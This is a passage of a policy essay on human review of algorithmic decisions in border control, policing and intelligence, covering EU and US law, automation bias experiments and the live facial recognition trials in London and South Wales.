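Belgium applied these rules to flights within the EU and to other international transport, such as trains and buses. In July 2017, the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, asked the country's Constitutional Court to annul the law. *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* explains that Belgian law lets associations challenge a statute directly, without finding an affected passenger. The Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which answered them in June 2022.

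The judges upheld the directive but interpreted it so narrowly that one commentary is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. Under the judgment, a state may process passenger data from all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat, and only for as long as strictly necessary. A court or independent body must be able to review that choice. Without such a threat, the state may include only particular routes, travel patterns or airports where there is evidence to justify it. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the CJEU's press release, describes the condition more broadly, as applying to any processing of data from flights within the EU. The judges also cut the retention period from five years to six months for the data of passengers with no apparent link to terrorism or serious crime.

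They then noted that individual review in 2018 and 2019 had found at least five in six of the software's matches to be wrong. The European Commission's evaluation gave similar figures for 2019. Software picked out 0.59 per cent of passengers for further examination, and units passed on 0.11 per cent to the authorities. On those figures, reviewers rejected about four matches in five, or 480 people for every 100,000 passengers.

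This is strong evidence that human review can do more than approve the software's output. Staff in these units disagreed with the software most of the time, and its errors would otherwise have reached the police. Some of the rejections were probably easy, since bookings often lack a date of birth and a reviewer can discard a match on learning that two people only share a name. The figures also don't include how many of the 110 were correct, or how many real suspects the reviewers rejected.

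In CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the judges set standards for the review and for what goes into it:

- National law must give reviewers clear and precise rules. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law forum, explains that the aims include preventing discrimination and keeping false matches from reaching the authorities.
- Reviewers need objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminated.
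- Units must document their reviews, so that they can monitor themselves and others can check that the processing was lawful.
- Practice must be uniform, so that a passenger's treatment does not depend on which reviewer handles the match.
- Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's result.
- The pre-determined criteria must take account of evidence in a passenger's favour as well as against.

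The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention. They reasoned that if nobody can find out why a program produced a match, the reviewer cannot check the match, and the passenger cannot contest it. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court, but they need not be shown the criteria during the administrative procedure.

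These standards require much more than that "a human" be involved. They specify what the reviewer has to look for and what record has to exist afterwards. However, the rule that the human result prevails helps only when a reviewer disagrees with the software, not when the reviewer defers to it. The judges also required states to give the units enough staff and equipment, but they set no minimum time for each review or maximum number of matches per reviewer. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* examines how the ruling handles the risk of discrimination in both the automated processing and the manual review. Manual review carries this risk too because a reviewer can share the assumptions of the officials who wrote the criteria.

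### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, which include most remote biometric identification and many of the tools that police, border and asylum authorities use to assess people. Article 14 requires the companies that make these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

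Article 14 also names automation bias. The overseer must be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This is unusual in a statute, and it shows that legislators knew a reviewer might simply follow the software. But this duty concerns only awareness, and the Act does not require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch errors. A company could probably comply with a warning in the manual and an hour of training.

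The safeguard for remote biometric identification is more concrete. No one may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed, but this depends on how independently they work, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it "disproportionate". Police and border bodies are the main users of remote biometric identification, so the exception could leave little of the rule. It also uses proportionality, which normally protects people from excessive interference by the state, in an odd way, to spare the state an excessive burden of checking. A second reviewer would be impractical in some situations, such as at a small border post at night, but the exception isn't limited to them.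 A member state could exempt all its police by statute. Even then, at least one person would have to be involved, since other provisions forbid adverse decisions based solely on a biometric match.

The Act also exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". For example, the system might do only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. Any system that profiles people remains high-risk, so most risk scores do not qualify for this exemption. For other tools, the maker assesses its own system and documents the reasons, so a claim that people make the real decision can again reduce protection.

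None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the list of uses that includes biometrics, policing and borders. Systems already in use get longer. Under the Act as adopted, public authorities had until August 2030 to bring them into line, and the EU's large border and migration databases had until the end of that year. The Omnibus did not postpone the Act's existing ban on most live facial recognition by police.

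### "A principal basis" in the United States

In April 2025 the Trump administration's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to apply safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI counts as high-impact when officials use its output as "a principal basis" for doing something that is legally binding or seriously affects, for example, someone's civil rights, privacy or safety. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Biden administration's earlier version also used the phrase "principal basis".

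If a use is high-impact, the agency must test it before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor it and train the operators. It must also ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and limited pilots are exempt.

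The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. In law enforcement, these include identifying suspects, matching faces or fingerprints, tracking vehicles over time and monitoring social media. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting that the output is not a principal basis for a decision. A tool may be used in a chain of decisions without being a principal basis for any of them, which is reasonable, since a program that converts scanned forms into text doesn't decide anything. But the memo also states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

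The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) oversees the immigration enforcement agency ICE and the border agency CBP. The department's January 2026 inventory listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and 108 as not. It labelled another 46 "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, the department's reason was that the tool only supported decisions. The department revised the inventory in July. The entries below come from FedScoop's two reports and Froude's article on the surveillance towers.

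| Tool | What it does | DHS classification | DHS's stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile Fortify | Lets agents compare a face or fingerprint with agency records on a phone | High-impact | None needed |
| ELITE, made by Palantir | Extracts information from records to help ICE officers find people | Presumed high-impact, determined not | It outputs only address data, which is not a principal basis for decisions |
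| Autonomous Surveillance Towers | Alert border agents when a camera detects a person | Not high-impact | The AI only alerts agents to things it has learned to detect |
| Consular Consolidated Database | Uses facial recognition to detect fraud in visa applications | Downgraded from high-impact in July | It is an advanced search function |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | Reads number plates | High-impact, but moved back to a pilot in July | None given |

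Emily Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, makes the fullest case against DHS in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). She argues that DHS avoids the safeguards by claiming that a human always reviews the output before acting, and that this claim rests on a myth. Reviewers cannot unsee a recommendation, and the system has already selected the sources and left out information before they read it. Agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, she says, so the towers' alerts determine where armed officers go.

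Parts of her account are too sweeping. DHS did put some enforcement tools in the high-impact class, including Mobile Fortify, and Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 law enforcement uses with the label. The table also doesn't list human review directly as a reason. It lists what the output is and that it doesn't settle anything, which implies that an official decides. DHS was more explicit under the Biden rules. Just Security reported that it classed some tools as not "rights-impacting" because a human reviews the output, even though the information might feed into an investigation or prosecution.

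Her main claim, that people cannot independently review an output they have seen, is also hard to reconcile with the European passenger units, where reviewers rejected most matches. But her argument about selection does not depend on that claim, because even a perfectly independent reviewer examines only the people the system picked out.

The Office of Personnel Management, which consulted OMB, has since explained what "a principal basis" means in federal hiring. Under its director's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), the test is "functional, not formal", and an agency has to identify what actually supplied the justification for the decision. An AI summary is not a principal basis if an official reads the application and reaches a conclusion from it. The summary is a principal basis if officials in practice ratify the output without looking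 at the underlying record, even if a review step appears on paper. A recorded rationale that merely restates the software's own is a sign of this.

Kupor's guidance covers only hiring and does not bind DHS in immigration enforcement, but it is the clearest available reading of the same phrase. Its result depends on the tool. A border agent who gets an alert from a tower can check the image to see whether four people are walking through the desert. The image then justifies sending a patrol, so the classification is defensible if agents do look. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that DHS policy treats the towers as detection tools only, while civil liberties groups reply that the government could later analyse their high-resolution images. That possibility is a good reason to regulate the images, but it doesn't make the alert a principal basis for a decision today.

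ELITE is harder to defend. Officers can often check whether somebody still lives at an address in a database only by going there. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* reports that ICE uses the tool to identify "targets" and relies on probabilistic confidence scores, which goes beyond the department's description of tidied-up address data. If officers go to a street because ELITE showed a cluster of likely addresses there, it is hard to see what else justified choosing that street. The decision to arrest a particular person may still rest on a warrant or an officer's own enquiries.

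The July revision makes these judgements harder to check. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that CBP downgraded a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that when DHS decides a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner". ICE removed the safeguard entries for its number plate tool when it relabelled the tool a pilot, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025.

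The memo requires operator training, testing, monitoring and a route of appeal only for high-impact uses, although these measures are the most likely to make human review work. Perversely, an agency that successfully argues that its officials make the real decisions is excused from the measures that would help them do so. DHS has a fair point that impact assessments for every search tool would waste effort and make the important ones easier to overlook. A modest fix would be to require evidence for an agency's claim that its officials make the decisions, such as the share of outputs they reject and a sample of their recorded reasons.

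### National security exemptions

Most of these rules do not apply to national security. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private company. If an intelligence service lends its facial recognition system to the police for a murder inquiry, the Act covers that use because the system is no longer used exclusively for national security. If the service runs the search itself and gives the police a name, it is much less clear whether the Act applies, because the police receive the name as intelligence and may not know that software produced it.

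The Council of Europe, the 46-country body to which the Strasbourg court belongs, opened its own treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to provide adequate oversight and effective procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. But under Article 3, states need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the treaty's scope. The national security exemption is wider than the AI Act's because it covers activities "related to" national security and omits the AI Act's word "exclusively".

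National laws follow the same pattern. In Britain, a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs the intelligence services and restricts solely automated decisions, but the services can claim an exemption when national security requires it. Privacy International concludes that British ministers continue to exempt the intelligence agencies from many of the rules even when they do regulate AI. OMB's requirements for high-impact AI do not apply to the American intelligence community, though OMB encourages it to follow them.

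Governments have a good reason for some of this. An agency can't notify a suspected spy that software has flagged him, and publishing the criteria would help him avoid detection. That justifies secrecy towards the target, but it doesn't explain why analysts should need less training or keep less detailed records, since proper training and full records would reveal nothing to him.

The European Convention on Human Rights still applies despite the exemptions, and the EU's Court of Justice still has jurisdiction in some cases. The Court of Justice could require a human check of the results from France's algorithms because telecoms companies did the processing. When an agency taps a cable itself, the European Court of Human Rights requires national law to set out the procedure for examining intercepted material, but lets the state decide how closely an analyst must look.

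## Automation bias: causes and laboratory evidence

An analyst can look at every result, fill in every record the law requires, and still adopt whatever the software suggested. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. An officer who has nothing but an alert to go on is therefore not biased if he follows it, but one who accepts a match between clear photographs of two different men probably is.

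Psychologists distinguish two errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation when other evidence contradicts it, as that officer did. An omission error is missing a problem because the system gave no alert. A border guard makes this error if she notices inconsistencies in a traveller's story but waves him through because the system hasn't flagged him. Engagement Officers see only alerts, so they can't make this error at the screen, but their colleagues on the pavement can if they half recognise a wanted man and let him pass because the camera missed him.

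### Why people follow the software

Divided attention is probably the best-supported explanation for automation bias. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people monitor automation badly when manual tasks compete for their attention. They found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and practice did not remove it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft while software monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed about a third of the software's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four in five when it varied. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

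Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments in which some participants followed the software even after calling up readings that contradicted it. They treat this as a failure of attention too, because these participants looked at the readings without taking them in.

Agreeing also takes less effort than disagreeing. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggestions from an AI system. People who had to correct the suggestions they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to mark them. Police software that lets an officer accept an alert with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would probably have a similar effect.

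Another cause is anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their own towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. Volunteers then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65, although everybody could see that the number came from a wheel.

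John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020) found a similar effect with faces. They asked several hundred volunteers to rate how alike two faces were, and told some of them that a computer or another person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. These labels moved the ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers were equally good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones with or without labels, but a "same" label made them accept less resemblance as a match. In live facial recognition, every pair of photographs an officer sees effectively carries a "same" label, because the software shows only pairs it has matched.

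People trust software more as it proves accurate, and much of that trust is reasonable. But people who have seen it get 200 cases right have little reason to examine the next one closely. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for British public bodies, observe that the problem seems to worsen as automation improves. Trust doesn't fully explain automation bias, however. Their review of research on AI in government found officials who had misgivings about an algorithm but used it anyway, and others who trusted one but did not use it. Asking reviewers how much they trust the software is therefore a poor way to find out what they do with it.

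Fear of blame is the explanation with the least direct evidence. An official who makes a mistake by following the software can put some of the blame on it, but has no such excuse after overriding it. In a 2021 study by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults judged doctors whose patients had come to harm. When an AI system had recommended standard treatment, they judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it.

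Accountability can also reduce automation bias. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which people who felt accountable examined their decisions more thoroughly and relied less on the automation. The effect of accountability may depend on which decisions people expect to answer for. An officer who must justify only his overrides has a reason to agree with the software, whereas having to justify every decision would give him a reason to check it.

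### What to measure

A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the software is weak evidence of automation bias when the software is usually right. Much stronger evidence comes from how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations and how they decide the same cases without the software's answer. In the invented example below, three teams each review 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong.

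| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct alerts accepted, of 900 | 880 | 830 | 830 |
| Wrong alerts accepted, of 100 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Overall agreement with the software | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Wrong matches accepted when judging the same 100 pairs unaided | 35 | 30 | 88 |
| Extra errors due to the software | 5 | 60 | 2 |

All three teams agree with the software 92 per cent of the time. Team A catches most of the software's mistakes. Team B accepts 90 wrong alerts. Without the software it would have made only 30 of those errors, so the recommendations caused the other 60. Team C also accepts 90 wrong alerts, but would have got almost all of them wrong without the software. Its officers can't tell these faces apart, so they need better photographs or more skill at comparing faces. Weakening the software's influence would hardly help them.

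An agency could get the unaided figure by showing comparable officers the same pairs, mixed with others, without revealing which ones the software had matched. It could also ask each reviewer for a judgement before showing the software's answer and again afterwards. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), an experiment on predicting how defendants would behave if released before trial, used both methods. One group never saw the algorithm's advice, and another made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and could then change its own. Testing for omission errors requires cases that the software missed, because reviewers can't overlook a target that isn't in the material.

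Live records rarely contain enough errors to measure how often officers catch them. London's cameras produced 17 false alerts in more than nine months of 2026. If officers had caught ten of them at the screen, their true catch rate could plausibly have been between about 36 and 78 per cent. Most of what researchers know about automation bias therefore comes from experiments in which they planted the errors.

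### The flight simulator experiments

The classic studies date from the 1990s and concern aviation, where automation had already taken over much of a pilot's work. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 students who flew a simplified simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the map and gauges never were.

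The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed an average of 0.18, or 3 per cent. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed these recommendations an average of 3.92 times, or 65 per cent of the time. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

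Overall, though, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. An agency that looked only at total accuracy would see that the aid helped on balance, but would miss that the errors it caused were concentrated in the cases where the software failed, which are the ones human review is meant to catch.

The students also did not especially trust the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

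A second experiment tested whether working in pairs reduces errors, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. Across both groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations (commission errors). Having a partner made no significant difference to either error. Showing the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference, nor did telling students that they must check every recommendation. Explaining the two errors beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 with normal training to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors.

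The experiment bears somewhat indirectly on the EU AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match, because the students in each pair shared a screen and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. It is better evidence about two officers at one monitor, each of whom may assume the other is checking.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found similar mistakes among airline pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. When the system falsely warned of an engine fire, every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they would not do so on a warning alone. Some also remembered seeing other signs of a fire that had not been there. This is a serious problem for auditing human review, because a reviewer can sincerely cite evidence he never saw.

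Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, so this result doesn't show that a sense of accountability can be instilled.

Experience gives only partial protection against automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the right rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

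In one respect, these experiments probably overstate how well police officers would catch errors. The students' aid failed at 12 events in 100, far more often than London's alerts are false, so officers there should be less watchful for errors than the students were. But officers also have more reason to check, because they may have to arrest someone and explain why, whereas a student who followed bad advice harmed nobody.

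### Risk scores change more than the answer

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested whether people can make good use of a risk score that predicts more accurately than they do. They recruited 554 people online and asked each to predict how 25 criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. The 304 who also saw an algorithm's risk score predicted more accurately than the 250 who did not, but still did worse than the score alone. They could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. The score also led to higher risk predictions for black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

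In a later experiment, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 people for decisions as well as predictions. Participants decided whether to release defendants or whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made them give more weight to risk. This shift increased the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9 per cent and reduced lending by 8.3 per cent.

None of the measures in the table above would detect this effect, because the score may be accurate and the person may have considered it carefully. A visa officer who sees a risk score for every applicant might think more about risk and less about the applicant's reasons for travelling. But these participants were members of the public, and an experienced judge or visa officer has settled views about how much risk to accept.

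### Do officials follow software more than people?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in the public sector and found none. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction about a teacher, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and made a decision about that teacher's job. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first experiment (605 people), the second (904 people), or the third (1,345 civil servants).

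The second experiment did find selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, in this case about an ethnic minority. It made no difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Zerilli and colleagues call this the "just like I thought" phenomenon and report some evidence of it in other research on officials.

The civil servants, however, did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a scandal had made them more aware of discrimination. Shortly before the experiment, news had emerged that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because an algorithm treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it, so the evidence for selective adherence comes mainly from the members of the public in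 the second study.

These findings don't contradict the flight simulator studies, because the comparison is different. Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from software with the same advice from a person. People could defer too much to both, as the volunteers in the face-matching experiment did when they gave equal weight to labels from computers and humans. The problem would then not be specific to software, but a reviewer who fails to catch a wrong match is still a poor safeguard, even if he would have believed a colleague too.

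### A security task in nine countries

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people's knowledge of AI affects their use of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a recommendation from an AI system and others from a human analyst, and both groups could change their answers.

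People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their competence. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own answers also mattered.

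If the pattern holds for officials, a short introductory course on AI might move some of them from needless suspicion to overconfidence. But the study compared different people at one time and did not train anyone. Its participants were members of the public answering a survey, whereas an air defence crew would have other sensors and a commander to consult.

### Experiments with language models

Since 2025, experiments have used chatbots, which give reasons in fluent prose as well as an answer. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles, some with access to an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even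 after it had misled them.

A trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors in three of the recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for doctors who saw only correct recommendations. Every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done better without it.

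In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study of hiring, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job applicants, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. People with no recommendations, or with unbiased ones, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, people chose that group's applicants up to 90 per cent of the time. If an employer had relied on these reviewers to correct the system's bias, they would mostly have reproduced it.

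The basic pattern is the same as in the 1990s. People do better when the system is right and worse when it is wrong, and they often can't tell whether it is right. The sizes of the effects aren't comparable, because puzzles, diagnoses and hiring decisions differ too much from one another and from watching gauges.

Automated output has become harder to check. A student in the laboratory could compare the automated aid with a gauge that was always correct. An intelligence analyst who reads a language model's summary of a thousand messages can check it only by reading the messages. If the summary leaves out the one that clears a suspect, the analyst makes an omission error without a realistic chance to avoid it. On a strict definition this may not be automation bias, because the contrary evidence was available only in theory.

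AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, add to the problem. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying close attention. They also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills that supervision requires, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from programmers' reports on their own work, so the extent of the effect among security officials is unknown.

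### When people ignore good advice

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject advice from software that people would accept from a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated it in 2015 with forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it afterwards, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than the model's.

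Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the reverse in a series of experiments where people made numerical estimates and then received advice. Participants gave the advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals with forecasting experience, including some who worked in American national security, gave the advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

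*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggests that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people are more likely to over-rely on software or be averse to it. It also notes that complexity and time pressure may increase over-reliance. Taken together, the experiments suggest that aversion is more likely when people have seen the software fail, when the judgement seems to require human qualities such as empathy, and when they are confident in their own expertise. People also tend to accept software that advises them more readily than software that acts on its own.

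Both tendencies could therefore appear in the same agency. Officers who check face matches under time pressure have good reason to defer if the matches are almost always right. An experienced detective who receives a daily list of "high-risk" people, most of whom do nothing, may soon stop reading it. Staff in the European passenger data units rejected at least five in six matches, but most of those rejections may have been correct, so the high rate is not necessarily a sign of aversion. Aversion is measured by how often reviewers reject recommendations that are right, as in the first row of the table above.

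*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation and was concentrated in decision-making tasks. The average covers both following the AI when it was wrong and ignoring it when it was right.

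The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If software is better than most officers at comparing photographs of strangers, this suggests that an officer's second look at the same two photographs will often add little. A reviewer would then help mainly by using information the software lacks, as officers do in the street check.

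## What reviewers do in policing, border control and military targeting

Researchers don't plant wrong answers in real police work as they might in an experiment, so field records can show how often officials follow the software but seldom how often they were right to. The most detailed records come from trials of live facial recognition in London and South Wales, where researchers sat in the van with the officers.

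### London, 2018 and 2019

The Metropolitan Police carried out ten trial deployments of facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex academics, Fussey and Murray (2019), observed the last six for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. They recorded each alert, how officers in the control room judged it, and what an identity check in the street then showed. The force saw a draft and chose not to reply. After publication it attacked the findings, according to the journalist Tony Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*.

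The software raised 42 alerts that could be analysed. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not, so nearly two in three stops were of the wrong person even after a human check.

The article's headline figure, that four in five people flagged were innocent, goes further than the evidence. It counts everyone who was not a verified match as innocent, including the 16 people officers never approached and the four they lost. The software was verifiably right about eight people and verifiably wrong about 14, and it is not known whether it was right about the other 20.

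Officers accepted the first seven alerts they could act on, and six were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third deployment, and from then on they rejected 16 of 35. Early briefings had told them that an alert is never enough by itself, but one briefing also claimed that the system was "100% effective". Officers may have become more sceptical with experience, but some of the later alerts were also easy to reject, such as two that matched a person with someone of a different sex.

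Fussey and Murray list the similarity score of every alert at the last four deployments, in Soho and Romford. Grouping the alerts by score gives this result:

| Similarity score | Stops of the right person | Stops of the wrong person | People lost in the crowd | Rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| 0.61 or higher | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The force had set the threshold at 0.55, as the manufacturer recommended. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops and lost two correct ones, a far better result than the officers achieved by looking at the pictures. That threshold was chosen with hindsight from 37 alerts, and the software has changed since, so it doesn't show whether today's 0.64 is the right setting. But it suggests that better software and a higher threshold explain more of the fall in wrong stops since 2019 than better reviewing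 does.

South Wales Police trained its operators to ignore the score and concentrate on the two images. Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, combined the London observations with a separate study of the Welsh trials. They found that operators often read out high scores anyway, and that in several London cases a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. As the table shows, the score was a better guide than the officers' eyes in Soho and Romford, so relying on it probably made them more accurate, but it also made their judgement less independent of the software they were supposed to be checking.

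### A presumption to intervene

Officers in the van had very little time to decide because the person was walking away. Sometimes they radioed a description to colleagues in the street before they had made up their minds. Each time, the colleagues tried to stop the person, even when the officers in the van then decided that the match was not credible. At Romford, officers adopted a rule that they would intervene if those in the van disagreed about a match. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

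On 17 December 2018, an officer made a near-instant decision and, because the radio and the tablets had both failed, chased a man on foot across Leicester Square. When officers had time to compare the pictures, they saw that he was the wrong man, because the man on the watchlist had moles and different-coloured eyes. The next day, one officer left the van to make a stop while a colleague was concluding that the two faces were too far apart in age. The officer who had acted quickly was right, and the police made an arrest.

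The Romford deployments also tested a second reviewer. Officers in the street carried phones that received each alert at the same time as the van, partly so that they could check the decisions made there. The phones also listed possible matches that scored below the threshold. The street officers never rejected a decision by officers in the van to stop somebody, but they frequently overruled decisions not to. At the final deployment, the street officers made the decisive choice to stop somebody at least five times. Two of these stops led to arrests, and three were of the wrong person, after officers in the van had dismissed the match.

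A second reviewer prevents wrong stops only if both reviewers have to agree. At Romford either reviewer could start a stop, so adding the second one led to more stops. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, which would have prevented those three errors. It would also have prevented one of the two arrests, because the reviewer in the van had wrongly rejected that match.

Neither reviewer could catch a mistake in the watchlist itself. At Romford the software correctly recognised someone whose case the courts had already dealt with, and officers stopped that person unnecessarily. Fussey and Murray count this match among the eight correct ones.

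### The same technology in South Wales

Fussey and colleagues list about 2,900 alerts from 12 events in South Wales between May 2017 and March 2018, of which operators judged 158, or 5 per cent, credible. Most of the alerts came from the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where poor photographs on the watchlist helped to produce 2,632 alerts and operators accepted 3 per cent of them. At the other events they accepted 80 of 268, or 30 per cent. In London, operators accepted 62 per cent.

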